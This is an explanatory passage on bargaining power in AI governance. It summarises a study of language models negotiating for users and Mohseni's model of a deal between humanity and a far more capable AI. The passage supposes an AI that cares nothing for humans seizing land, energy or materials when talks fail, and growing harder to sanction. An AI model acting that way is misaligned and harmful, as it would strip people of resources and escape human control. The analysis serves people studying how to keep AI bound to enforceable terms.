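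Stakeholders may also use AI systems of unequal ability to negotiate for them. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues had language models bargain with each other as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some models got significantly better deals for their users than others. Some also made costly mistakes, such as spending more than their budget or accepting unreasonable terms.

A party with a stronger negotiator has an advantage that its fallback doesn't reflect. The advantage acts more like a larger bargaining weight, except that nobody chose it or can easily see it. A designer can remove much of it by computing the agreement with a formula instead of letting the models negotiate. But in a scheme like Dalrymple's, each stakeholder also submits its own world model and specification, and a party with a better AI could probably write ones that served its interests better. Giving every stakeholder the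 same AI to prepare its submission would help, though some would still have more staff to direct it.

### What a bargain guarantees the weaker side

Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models the most unequal case, a bargain between humanity and a far more capable AI. He distinguishes how well off humans were before the AI existed from their fallback, which is how well off they would be if bargaining with it failed. Discussions of mutual benefit often confuse the two. Bargaining guarantees humans only the fallback, which may be lower than what they had before if the AI can take land, energy or materials from them when talks fail. An agreement can then improve on the fallback for both sides and still leave humans worse off than if they had never built the AI.

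In the model, the two sides divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI makes each unit more productive when humans use it. If it makes resources four times as productive, humans need a quarter of them to be as well off as before.

How much humans get depends on how useful they are to the AI. Suppose the AI cares nothing for humans. If it could produce 60% as much without their help, it would give up at most 40% of the resources for their cooperation, which is more than the quarter they need to restore what they had. If it could produce 80% as much alone, it would give up at most 20%, which is less than they need. The AI's overall capability doesn't change these percentages, because it increases what the AI can produce with and without humans in the same proportion.

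Even useful humans can end up worse off if the AI has most of the bargaining weight, because this pushes them towards what they would get without a deal. If a breakdown in bargaining would halve their welfare, they may end up with little more than half, unless the AI has to give them more to keep them working.

Humans also have leverage if they can penalize the AI when talks fail. Mohseni shows that, if the AI doesn't care about humans, these penalties and its dependence on humans must together be large enough to cover the share humans need. The penalties are measured relative to what the AI can produce, so the same penalty gives humans less leverage as the AI becomes more capable.

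If several identical groups can each supply what the AI depends on, they undercut one another until each gets only its fallback, so being needed doesn't by itself give a group bargaining power. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small group that controls a scarce input stays better off than before until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else needs the AI to care about them well before that point. The same reasoning suggests that hospitals would do worse bargaining separately with one AI supplier than bargaining together.

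These results come from a model in which Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent and harder to sanction as it improves. If people keep finding new tasks that AI needs them for, their leverage could last. If the AI can get everything it wants without taking what humans have, humans lose nothing when bargaining breaks down. The model can also apply to a world in which AI remains a tool. The people who control it are then the stronger party, and everyone else depends on how much those people care about them.

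Mohseni recommends binding AI to future terms while humans can still stop the move to more capable and independent systems, because any later commitment would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. Weak stakeholders in an AI specification have a similar reason to settle the fallback and the list of parties early, while the stronger side still needs their consent. These terms protect weak stakeholders later only if someone can still enforce them. If the enforcer is an AI, that protection depends on whether the AI cares about the people it is supposed to protect.
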